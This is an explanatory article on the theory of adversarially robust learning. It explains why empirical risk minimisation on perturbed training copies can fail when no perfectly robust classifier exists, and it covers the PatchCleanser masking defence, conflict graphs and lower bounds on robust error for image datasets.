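# Why training on adversarially perturbed copies can fail when no perfectly robust classifier exists

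## Classifiers, perturbations and training on perturbed copies

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to keep giving the right answer when someone alters an input to cause a mistake. A common way to pursue it is to add altered copies of every training example to the training data and pick the classifier with the fewest errors on the enlarged set. When no available classifier gets every copy right, this method can pick a poor one. Suppose every example has ten altered copies. One classifier gets all ten copies of a single example wrong, and another gets one copy wrong on each of nine examples. The method picks the second classifier because it makes nine errors rather than ten, even though an attacker can fool it on nine examples and the first on only one.

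This work has a practical motivation. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions invisible noise that fools image recognition systems and small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. A robust classifier has to withstand every such alteration, because an attacker needs only one that works.

### Learning from labelled examples

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label. *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) illustrates this with a firm's employees, where x records an employee's performance, such as hours worked, and y is whether the employee deserves a bonus. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D and must produce a classifier h that predicts the labels of new examples from D.

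The learner chooses h from a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of candidate classifiers. One very simple class contains the rule "give a bonus to anyone with at least t hours" for every threshold t. Neural networks with a given layout form a far larger class, with one classifier for every setting of the network's parameters.

Training error is the fraction of the m examples that a classifier gets wrong. Test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from D wrong. Test error matters in use, but the learner can measure only training error, so the standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is to choose the classifier in H that makes the fewest errors on the m examples. This is easy for thresholds. The learner sorts the employees by hours and tries one threshold in each gap, since all thresholds within a gap label the employees alike. For richer classes the computation can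 be very hard, so theorists often assume an ERM oracle, a black box that returns a best classifier in H for any dataset.

Low training error reliably indicates low test error only if H is not too rich for the number of examples. A class that can produce any pattern of labels on the training examples will fit random labels as well as true ones, so its low training error is no evidence of low test error. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of labels to those points, some classifier in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

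Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. For an employee with 40 hours, a threshold of 39 grants the bonus and a threshold of 41 refuses it, so both labels are possible. With two employees, at 38 and 42 hours, no threshold can reward the first and refuse the second, and the same is true of any other pair. Rules that reward everyone within an interval of hours have VC dimension 2. They can produce every labeling of any two points but not of three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.

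A sample of order (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that training error and test error differ by at most ε for every classifier in H at once. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples. In ordinary learning, with no adversary, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM is then enough to learn it.

### What the adversary may do

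An adversary can alter inputs at test time. In the bonus example, a manager might round an employee's hours up or down. The perturbation set U(x) contains every version of x that the adversary may present, and k is the largest number of versions any input has. The adversary sees x and then picks a version from U(x), but the correct label is still that of x. The training examples are clean, unlike in data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

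For images, the textbook perturbation is a small change to many pixels. U(x) then contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small amount γ:

$$U(x)=\{z:\ \|x-z\|_\infty\le\gamma\}.$$

An augmented dataset containing every perturbed copy would be too large to write out. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numerical values. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the image has about 3 to the power 3,072 versions, a number with 1,466 digits.

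Masking gives a much smaller set. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against adversarial patches, which are square regions that can sit anywhere on an image and whose pixels the attacker controls completely. The possible positions can be listed, even though the possible patches are far too numerous. The defence therefore blanks out parts of the image with a fixed set of masks, chosen so that wherever a patch of the assumed size sits, at least one mask covers it completely. Larger masks allow a smaller set. For a one-dimensional image of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide, five masks of width two suffice, as do three masks of width three.

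The defence applies these masks in pairs. Xiang and colleagues prove that if a classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, their procedure returns the correct label whatever the patch contains and wherever it is. For training, U(x) can therefore be the set of two-masked copies of x. A set of K masks has K(K+1)/2 distinct pairs, counting a mask paired with itself, so the three masks above give six copies.

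### Three ways of counting errors

The ordinary error of a classifier ignores U altogether. Its robust error is the probability that a random example has at least one version the classifier gets wrong:

$$R_U(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y]\right].$$

The bracketed indicator equals 1 when h mislabels z and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum over U(x), an example counts as one error if h mislabels at least one version in U(x), no matter how many it mislabels. On a training set, an average over the m examples replaces the expectation. If U(x) contains only x, robust error equals ordinary error.

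OPT is the lowest robust error that any classifier in H achieves. A problem is robustly realisable when OPT is zero, and robustly unrealisable, or agnostic, when it is above zero. OPT depends on the data, U and H, so a richer class or a weaker adversary can lower it.

The augmented dataset consists of the training examples and all their perturbed copies, where each copy has the same label as the original example. A classifier's augmented error is the number or fraction of points in this dataset that it misclassifies. Each misclassified copy counts separately, even if several come from the same example.

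An example with three invented employees shows how much the counts can differ. A manager can report each employee's hours as one or three above or below the true number, which makes four altered copies per employee.

| Employee | True hours | Deserves bonus | Altered reports | Wrong at threshold 40 | Wrong at threshold 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | no | 31, 33, 35, 37 | none | none |
| B | 38 | no | 35, 37, 39, 41 | 41 | none |
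| C | 42 | yes | 39, 41, 43, 45 | 39 | 39, 41 |

The threshold of 40 hours makes no mistakes on the true hours, so its ordinary error is 0 out of 3. The augmented dataset has 15 points, three originals and twelve copies, and the threshold misclassifies two of them, an augmented error of about 13%. Those two errors are on copies of different employees. The manager can cheat C out of a bonus and obtain one for B, so the robust error is 2 out of 3, or 67%.

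Moving the threshold to 42 leaves the ordinary error at zero and the augmented error at 2 out of 15. But both misclassified copies now belong to C, so the robust error drops to 1 out of 3. No rule can do better on these employees, because B and C can both end up with a report of 39 hours, so OPT on this sample is 1/3. Thresholds 40 and 42 both make two errors on the augmented dataset, the fewest any threshold can make, so ERM may return either one, even though 42 attains OPT and 40 has twice the robust error.

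Gaps between ordinary and worst-case performance are large in real systems too. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories of image, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified robust accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The certified figure is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks, so its robust error with respect to masking is 37.9%. This may overstate its error under the patch attack itself, since a mistake on a masked copy does not guarantee that any actual patch succeeds. It may also be higher than OPT, because a different classifier might do better.

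### Three procedures that often share a name

ERM on the augmented dataset fixes all the copies in advance and passes them to an ordinary learning procedure. It looks for

$$\underset{h\in H}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sum_{z\in\{x_i\}\cup U(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y_i],$$

and so minimises augmented error. Its attraction is convenience: existing training software needs no modification, only more data.

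Robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, puts a maximum where the previous formula has its inner sum:

$$\underset{h\in H}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{z\in U(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y_i].$$

Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) minimises robust error on the training examples. In the employee example, it would accept a threshold of 42 and reject 40. Running an ERM oracle on the augmented dataset does not solve the same problem, because ERM counts the error on each point separately, while RERM has to group the points by the example they came from. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, therefore treat access to RERM as a much stronger assumption than access to ERM. Low robust error on the training set does not by itself guarantee low robust error on new examples.

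People usually train neural networks adversarially when U(x) is too large to list. Training takes many small steps. Each step takes a few examples, searches each one's perturbation set for a version on which the current network does badly, and adjusts the network's parameters to do better on the versions found. With the threshold at 40, a successful search would return the report of 41 for B and 39 for C. The search runs again after the parameters change and may return different versions, so there is no fixed augmented dataset. At any one step, an example normally contributes only the version that the search returned.

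Adversarial training tries to reduce the worst-case training loss, so it is closer to RERM than to ERM on copies. It only approximates RERM, because the search can miss the most damaging perturbation and the parameter updates may not reach the best network. It also replaces the count of errors with a smooth loss, a penalty that varies gradually with the network's output, because we can't tell from a raw count which small change to the parameters would help.

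The literature does not consistently distinguish these names. Montasser describes fitting a model to the training data and its adversarial examples as "popularly known as adversarial training" and writes the RERM formula beneath it. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, use "adversarial training procedure" for ERM on the original examples and all their perturbations. Their proof that ERM on these copies can fail does not by itself show that a method that searches for the worst perturbation fails in the same way.

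*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that PatchCleanser fine-tunes its classifier with Cutout, which blanks out parts of training images. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the same step as adding pairs of masks at random locations and running ERM. With random masks, the learner doesn't need the full list of copies, but the training objective doesn't change much. If the procedure draws copies evenly from U(x), the chance of misclassifying a random copy equals the fraction of copies misclassified, so minimising errors on random copies still minimises an average over copies.

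### Where the question comes from

Feige and colleagues posed the learning problem in 2015, calling it corrupted inputs. In their model, each input has a limited number of possible corruptions, which the learner knows, and the adversary chooses among them after seeing the input. The adversary may corrupt every example, but only with the corruptions permitted for that example, whereas older models of malicious noise let an adversary corrupt a small fraction of the examples in any way. Their loss is the expectation of a maximum, as in robust error, and they treat learning as a game in which the learner tries to minimize this loss and the adversary tries to maximize it.

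They found that a learner equipped only with an ERM oracle could play this game well for finite hypothesis classes, by calling the oracle repeatedly and using a mixture of the classifiers it returns. Five years later, Montasser and colleagues asked what any ordinary learning algorithm, used as a black box, could achieve when a perfectly robust classifier exists.

PatchCleanser trains a classifier with a single ERM call on a dataset augmented with masked copies. Ahmadi, Blum, Montasser and Stangl (2023 preprint, published in 2024 in the proceedings of a conference on AI and statistics) asked whether this still works when no classifier in H is correct on every masked copy. They showed that it can fail by constructing an arrangement of points on a line for which ERM on the augmented dataset returns a threshold with many times the lowest achievable robust error.

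## Why one training run is enough when a perfectly robust classifier exists

If at least one classifier in H labels every perturbed copy correctly, one ERM call on the augmented dataset returns a classifier with zero robust error on the training examples. The proof relies on assumptions that practical systems such as PatchCleanser only partly meet.

### Robust and ordinary realisability

A problem is robustly realisable if H contains a classifier h* that is correct on every version of essentially every example:

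$$\exists\, h^*\in H:\quad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\exists\, z\in U(x):\ h^*(z)\neq y\big]=0.$$

Ordinary realisability requires only that h* be correct on the original inputs. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) defines robust realisability by replacing ordinary error with robust error in that definition.

The three employees from the previous section show the difference. A and B, with 34 and 38 hours, deserve no bonus, and C, with 42, does. Any threshold above 38 and up to 42 fits these true hours, so the sample is realisable in the ordinary sense. If the manager can misreport by one hour, B's altered reports are 37 and 39, and C's are 41 and 43. Any threshold above 39 and up to 41 gets every report right, so the sample is also robustly realisable. If we change only U, so that the manager can also misreport by three hours as in the original example, no threshold gets every report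 right, because B and C can both be reported as working 39 hours.

If some member of H produced the labels, a problem is realisable in ordinary learning, but not always in robust learning. A threshold of 40 gives A, B and C their correct labels at their true hours, yet it classifies B differently at 37 and at 41. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* therefore restricts each classifier to the inputs on which it has zero robust error with respect to its own labels. For a threshold of 40 and misreports of one or three hours, these are the employees with fewer than 37 hours or at least 43.

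### The zero-error argument

Make three assumptions:

- some h* in H labels every point of the augmented dataset correctly;
- the augmented dataset contains every version in U(x) of every training example;
- the ERM oracle is exact, so it returns a classifier with the fewest errors possible.

The oracle is exact, so it returns a classifier ĥ that makes the fewest possible errors on the augmented dataset. Because h* makes no errors there, ĥ makes none either. The dataset contains every version of each training example that the adversary could present, so the robust error of ĥ on the training set is zero.

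ERM adds up errors over copies while robust error takes a maximum, but for a single example

$$\sum_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}[\hat h(z)\neq y]=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}[\hat h(z)\neq y]=0.$$

A sum of zeros and ones is zero only when every term is zero. Weighting the copies doesn't change this, provided every weight is positive. When OPT is above zero, the sum and the maximum can rank classifiers differently, so the argument no longer holds.

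The classifier that ERM returns need not be h*. With misreports of one hour, h* might be the threshold at 40 and ERM might return 39.5, which is just as robust on these employees. Without the copies, ERM could return 38.5, since that threshold classifies all three employees correctly on their true hours. The manager could then get B a bonus by reporting 39, so the robust error would be 1/3 even though OPT is zero.

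The augmented dataset includes the original examples, but robust error counts only mistakes on U(x). If U(x) leaves out x itself, a classifier can have zero robust error and still mislabel x, which makes its error on the augmented dataset nonzero. Masking is one such case, because every image in U(x) has at least one mask on it. The argument still holds if h* also labels the originals correctly, or if the learner trains only on the masked copies.

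Fitting every copy correctly matters more as the number of copies grows. PatchCleanser's usual masks produce 666 copies of each image, so a learner that gets one copy in a thousand wrong makes an average of two thirds of an error per image. If the errors all fall on different images, two thirds of the images have a wrong copy. Montasser shows that a learner which guarantees only low ordinary error can still be enough, because an algorithm that calls it repeatedly can build a predictor with zero robust training error when the training set is robustly realisable.

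### From the training set to new inputs

Zero robust error on the training examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, prove that it does when the adversary has a finite set 𝒯 of transformations, such as a list of masks or rotations. Their method applies every transformation to every training example, keeps the labels, and calls ERM once on the result. If some classifier in H has zero error under every transformation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned classifier has error at most ε under each of them, given a sample of size

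$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal{T})\,\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The class H∘𝒯 contains every rule of the form "apply T, then classify with h". Its VC dimension is at most of order VC(H) + log|𝒯|. To see why, fix m inputs and count the ways these rules can label them. After any one transformation, H can label the transformed inputs in a number of ways that grows only polynomially in m. Using all |𝒯| transformations multiplies this bound by at most |𝒯|. Shattering m points requires 2^m labelings, so the extra factor of |𝒯| raises the largest possible m by only about log|𝒯|.

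The sample size also grows roughly as 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in the previous section's general bound, so halving ε takes a little over twice as many examples instead of four times. This is because a fixed classifier with true error above ε gets all m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. That probability shrinks exponentially in m, so a perfect fit is strong evidence of low error.

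For masks, the bound can be tighter. Masking multiplies each pixel by 0 or 1, which is a linear operation. If H consists of networks whose first layer can be any linear map, that layer can absorb the mask, so masking an image and then classifying it is the same as applying another network in H. Montasser, Shao and Abbe show that for such classes the VC dimension of H∘𝒯 is no larger than that of H, however many masks there are.

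Their notion of error is weaker than robust error. They measure the error under each transformation separately and take the largest, which corresponds to an adversary who must choose one transformation before seeing any input. For robust error, the adversary can choose a different transformation for each input. If different transformations cause mistakes on different inputs, robust error can be as much as |𝒯| times their measure. Both are zero on the training set here, but guaranteeing robust error of at most ε on new inputs would require applying their theorem with an error bound of ε/|𝒯|.

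The single ERM call can also require a very large dataset. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and 666 copies of each would make roughly 866 million. Montasser, Shao and Abbe note that a learner can instead make several ERM calls on small samples, each proportional in size to VC(H), and combine the results. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the size of the full augmented dataset.

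### Leaving some perturbations out

An ERM oracle can process only a finite dataset, so if there are infinitely many perturbations, the learner must leave some out. Montasser, Shao and Abbe give an example of what can then happen. The only data point is x = 5, with a negative label. The adversary can shift it by any whole number, to 6, 7, 8 and so on. H consists of thresholds, which label every point at or above some t positive. Adding the rule that labels everything negative to H ensures that a perfectly robust classifier exists, so OPT is zero.

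Suppose the learner includes the shifts from 1 to 100. Every threshold above 105 labels all the points in the dataset correctly, and ERM may return 105.5. The adversary then shifts the example to 106, so the robust error is 100% even though the ERM oracle was exact, the augmented error was zero and a perfect classifier was available. With a million shifts, ERM can fail in the same way at a larger threshold.

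Omitting copies is sometimes harmless. With thresholds, training on the single point 105 gives the same protection as training on all hundred shifts, because a threshold that labels 105 negative also labels every lower point negative. But if H is rich enough to label points in any pattern, ERM can return a classifier that is right on every copy in the dataset and wrong on every other copy.

Linear classifiers fall between these extremes. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (2019) studies how many added points guarantee that every linear separator of the augmented data has a positive margin, meaning that its boundary stays some distance from all the original examples. Such a classifier withstands sufficiently small shifts in any of infinitely many directions. In d dimensions, the guarantee requires at least d + 1 added points, however they are chosen. If the added points must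 be bounded perturbations of the training examples, it requires at least as many as there are training examples. Polynomially many copies with random noise of a well-chosen size are enough to achieve a constant fraction of the largest possible margin.

### How PatchCleanser makes the list finite

There are too many possible adversarial patches to list, but PatchCleanser replaces that list with a list of 666 masked images. A square patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of an image of 224 by 224. It has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each and fits in 37,249 positions, so the number of combinations has 7,403 digits.

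It starts from 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. For this patch size, the construction of Xiang and colleagues gives masks of 64 by 64 pixels, starting at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each side. A patch that extends past column 63, the last column of the first mask, must start at column 33 or later, where the next mask begins. The same holds for each following mask and for the rows, so at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is.

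Nothing identifies that mask in advance, so the defence applies each of the 36 masks separately to the image and classifies the results. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns the common label. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set, in turn, as a second mask. If all the predictions for one of these first masks agree, it returns their label. If none of the first masks passes this test, it returns the majority label.

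The guarantee holds if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, a property called two-mask correctness. Suppose it does, and an attacker adds a patch. Call a mask that covers the patch m*. With m* applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with m* applied, so the prediction is correct. A wrong answer could come about in three ways, and two-mask correctness rules out each:

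- All 36 first-round predictions agree on a wrong label. This is impossible because the prediction under m* is correct.
- A minority mask with a wrong prediction passes the second round. This is impossible because one of the second masks is m*, which removes the patch and makes the prediction correct, so the predictions disagree.
- The defence falls back on a wrong majority. In that case m* was itself in the minority, and every pair that includes m* gives the correct label, so the defence would already have returned that label.

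This argument does not depend on what the patch contains. The 36 masks form 36 × 37/2 = 666 pairs, and a learner that achieves zero robust error on the resulting copies has protected its training images against every patch of the assumed size.

The second round defeats an attacker who manipulates the vote. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round and reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. In its main setup, six masks cover each possible patch. When predictions disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. But an attacker may be able to influence every prediction whose mask misses the patch. If one of those predictions stays correct, the correct label appears seven times and a wrong majority label can win. The rule as described does not exclude this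 case, so the 75.5% may not be the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's figure.

Using fewer masks does not make the learner's problem easier, because each mask must be larger. Four masks give only ten pairs, but each mask must measure 128 by 128 pixels to leave no gaps, and two side by side hide more than half of the image. Xiang and colleagues report 44.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet with four masks and 62.2% with 36. Defending an image takes 672 milliseconds with 36 masks and 79 with four, compared with 17 for the same network without a defence. According to *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), many such defences typically need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model.

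### What the trained networks achieve

Xiang and colleagues place two random masks, each 128 by 128 pixels, on every training image. These masks have four times the area of the ones the defence uses against a 2% patch, and their positions do not come from the defence's grid. The training set is therefore not the full list of 666 copies per image. Gradient-based training is also not an exact ERM oracle, so the zero-error argument does not strictly apply. Random masking still helps, in some cases a great deal. The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer.

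| Test images | Patch size | ResNet, no masks in training | ResNet, random masks | Transformer, no masks in training | Transformer, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (10 easy ImageNet classes) | 2% | 88.1% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2% | 41.6% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 2.4% | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| SVHN (digits in house numbers) | 2.4% | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% |

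None of these networks reaches 100%, so none is the perfectly robust classifier that the argument requires. Even in the best result, 96.4% on ImageNette, the transformer misclassifies 3.6% of test images under at least one pair of masks. On ImageNet, the transformer without any defence labels only 84.8% of clean test images correctly, even with no masks applied.

These figures do not prove that OPT is above zero. A better classifier might exist that training failed to find, or the network might do better on its training images than on the test images. But some of the errors clearly come from the images themselves. Xiang and colleagues find that certified accuracy on ImageNet tends to be lower for small objects, which a patch or mask can hide completely. Certified accuracy is 100% for some classes, such as hamsters, and 4% for the class "screen".

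Traffic signs are an extreme case. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser with 36 masks to German road signs. With two networks trained without masks, the defence labelled 93.8% and 96.1% of clean images correctly, but its certified accuracies were 1.7% and 4.8%. The weaker network misclassified about 3% of images when a single mask was at the border and 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. It had two-mask correctness on none of the 651 speed-limit test signs. Training on pairs of the defence's masks raised the certified accuracies to 53.5% and 60.0%. However, a mask over the centre can still hide the digits, and without them the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

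## Why data may allow no perfectly robust classifier

OPT, the lowest achievable robust error, can be above zero for three reasons. Two examples with different labels may share a perturbed copy, some labels may be wrong, or H may be too weak to tell the classes apart. A larger model truly fixes only the last problem.

### Shared perturbations, noisy labels and weak classes

Employees B and C from the first section share a perturbation because the manager can report 39 hours for both, but only C deserves a bonus. A classifier receives only the report, so its answer to 39 is wrong for one of them. This is true of any classifier, from a simple threshold to an enormous neural network. The only remedy is to change the problem, for example by giving the manager less freedom or by adding a second input that differs between B and C and that the manager cannot alter.

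Noisy labels can also make a perfectly robust classifier impossible. If the records contain two employees with 40 hours, one marked as deserving a bonus and the other not, every classifier gets one of them wrong even without an adversary.

A richer class of classifiers can robustly fit a wrong label that lies far from the others. Suppose employees with 45, 50 and 55 hours all deserve a bonus, the records wrongly say "no" for the one with 50, and the manager can misreport by one hour. Every threshold fails on at least one of the three. A richer class might contain the rule "give a bonus except between 49 and 51 hours", which has zero robust error on these records. But this rule repeats the clerical mistake and will refuse a bonus to the next employee with 50 hours. The richer class lowers the measured error without improving decisions, and the proper remedy is to correct the record.

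The class H may be too weak to contain a perfectly robust classifier. Suppose the firm rewards moderate hours, so employees with 20 and 60 hours deserve no bonus and one with 40 does. The manager can again misreport by one hour. All the labels are correct, and no two employees can have the same report. But every threshold fails on at least one employee, because a threshold that rewards 40 hours also rewards 60. OPT is therefore 1/3 for thresholds. If H contains intervals, the rule "between 30 and 50 hours" classifies every report correctly, and OPT drops to zero.

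### The conflict graph

We can measure the damage from shared perturbations without choosing an H. The conflict graph has a point for every training example and an edge between two points if their labels differ and their perturbation sets share some version z. Feige and colleagues call it the interference graph. Two identical inputs with different labels also have an edge between them, provided they have at least one version. The wrongly recorded employee with 50 hours has no edges, since no neighbour can share a report with that employee.

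A classifier fails on an example if it misclassifies at least one version of it. For every edge, any classifier gives the shared version z a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two examples. The examples on which it fails therefore include at least one endpoint of every edge, which makes them a vertex cover.

The converse holds if H is unrestricted. Choose any vertex cover and build a classifier as follows. Given a report z, list the examples outside the cover that the adversary could have turned into z. These all have the same label, because two with different labels would have an edge between them that the cover fails to touch. The classifier outputs their common label, or any label if the list is empty. It is then correct on every version of every example outside the cover. With m training examples and no restriction on the classifier,

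$$\min_{h}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{z\in U(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[h(z)\neq y_i]=\frac{\text{size of the smallest vertex cover}}{m}.$$

The same graph also gives the adversary's best plan. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. For each edge in a matching, the adversary can present the same z for both examples and force one error. Every vertex cover is at least as large as every matching, because each matched edge needs its own point in the cover. With two labels, every edge joins two examples with different labels, and by König's theorem the smallest cover and the largest matching in such a graph have equal size. The learner can therefore limit its errors to the number the adversary can force.

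Five invented employees show the calculation. The manager can misreport by one or three hours.

| Employee | True hours | Deserves bonus | Possible reports | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36 | no | 33, 35, 37, 39 | R |
| Q | 38 | no | 35, 37, 39, 41 | R |
| R | 42 | yes | 39, 41, 43, 45 | P, Q, S |
| S | 46 | no | 43, 45, 47, 49 | R, T |
| T | 52 | yes | 49, 51, 53, 55 | S |

The graph has four edges: P–R, Q–R, R–S and S–T. P–R and S–T share no employee, so they form a matching, and a cover needs at least two employees. R and S are enough because together they touch all four edges. The manager can report 39 for both P and R and 49 for both S and T, which forces two errors on any classifier. So the lowest robust error is 2/5, even though all five employees have a conflict.

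A threshold of 45 attains this value because it errs only on R and S. The reports of P and Q run from 33 to 41 and should get a "no", and those of T run from 49 to 55 and should get a "yes". So OPT is 2/5 for thresholds as well. In general, the smallest cover gives only a lower bound on OPT for a restricted H. For example, the conflict graph of the employees with 20, 40 and 60 hours has no edges, yet no threshold gets all three right.

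Feige and colleagues extend the result from a training set to a known distribution by weighting each input by its probability. The learner looks for the cover with the least total weight, and the adversary may split an input's weight among several partners. The two values are again equal, and the learner gains nothing by randomising its predictions. A graph with a point for every possible input is usually too large to process, so Feige and colleagues give an algorithm that labels a single report by examining only the nearby part of the graph. Its error is close to the minimum if each input has few conflicts.

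With three or more labels, the cover and the matching can differ in size. Suppose three examples have three different labels, and each pair shares a version but no version belongs to all three. A deterministic classifier must get at least two examples wrong, although the largest matching has just one edge. Randomising now reduces the expected error from 2/3 to 1/2 if the classifier chooses between the two possible labels of each shared version with equal probability. If one version belongs to all three examples, randomising does not help.

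*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases by recording both pairs and larger groups of examples that share a perturbed version. A linear program then gives the lowest error any randomised classifier can achieve. Finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

### How many conflicts image datasets contain

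If the adversary can move an image by at most ε, two images can be perturbed into the same image when they are at most 2ε apart, since both can move to the point halfway between them. Building a conflict graph for a dataset therefore requires only the distances between its images. Which images conflict depends heavily on how distance is measured. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an adversary with an L2 limit of 3 can turn nine black pixels white.

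*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) computes the bound for two classes by pairing every image of one class with an image of the other. If C is the smallest possible fraction of pairs that do not conflict, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is (1 − C)/2. Suppose each class has 2,000 images and at most 500 pairs can conflict. Then C is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75, and the lowest error is 12.5%, which is the 500 forced errors divided by the 4,000 images. The formula also covers continuous distributions, where there are no individual examples to match.

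The bound was computed for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under L∞, the bound for the first two datasets is zero at almost every radius tested, but it jumps to 50% at a radius of 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, it stays at zero up to a radius of 0.2, about twice the largest radius at which defences had shown any success at the time.

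Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measure the separation of classes directly in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they find the nearest training image with a different label, again in L∞ distance. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. The last column gives half the smallest distance between training images, which is the radius at which the first conflict would appear in the training set.

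| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Radius of first training conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of its classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

At the usual radii, none of these datasets has a conflict, apart from a few bad records. SVHN contains one image that appears twice with different labels and one very noisy image. The table's figure for SVHN excludes these three of the 73,257 examples. Any classifier must get one of the two duplicates wrong, which gives a robust error of about 0.001%. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated pairs and two other noisy images. Noisy labels of this kind therefore account for almost none of the robust error of trained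 networks.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists if any two classes are separated by at least 2r. This classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest point. An input that moves by less than r remains within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label does not change. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that robustness must reduce accuracy. The result is consistent with the lower bounds of Bhagoji and colleagues, because both papers find the lowest possible error to be zero at the usual L∞ radii.

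Substantial conflict does appear at larger L2 radii. Dai and colleagues compute the lowest possible robust error for telling apart the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST:

| L2 radius | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
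| 4 | not computed | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The steep rise is consistent with the distances between images of different digits. The average L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image of another digit ranges from 4.33 for ones to 7.07 for zeros, and at a radius of 3, any two images of different digits conflict if they are up to 6 apart. In CIFAR-10, the corresponding averages range from 8.22 to 10.91, so conflicts need a larger radius. The bound for CIFAR-10 is zero at L2 radii of 1 and 2.

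The full training set gives higher figures than the smaller sample because adding images adds conflicts. A bound from a finite sample therefore probably understates the lowest possible error on the underlying distribution, and finding no conflicts among 50,000 images does not imply that there are none among all the images that could occur.

With masks, robust error can be far lower on the training sample than on the distribution. On the German road signs of the previous section, a mask over the digits makes different speed limits look alike. But two photographs almost never agree on every pixel outside the mask, so a conflict graph of the photographs would have few edges, if any. A classifier from a rich enough class could memorise which sign stood in front of which background and reach zero robust error on the training set, but it could only guess the speed limit on a new sign with masked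 digits.

### Attacked images that people misread

Distances between existing images also don't show what the points between them look like. All the definitions here give a perturbed image the label of the original, which makes sense only if the perturbation leaves the content recognisable. Two recent papers question whether this holds for standard attacks.

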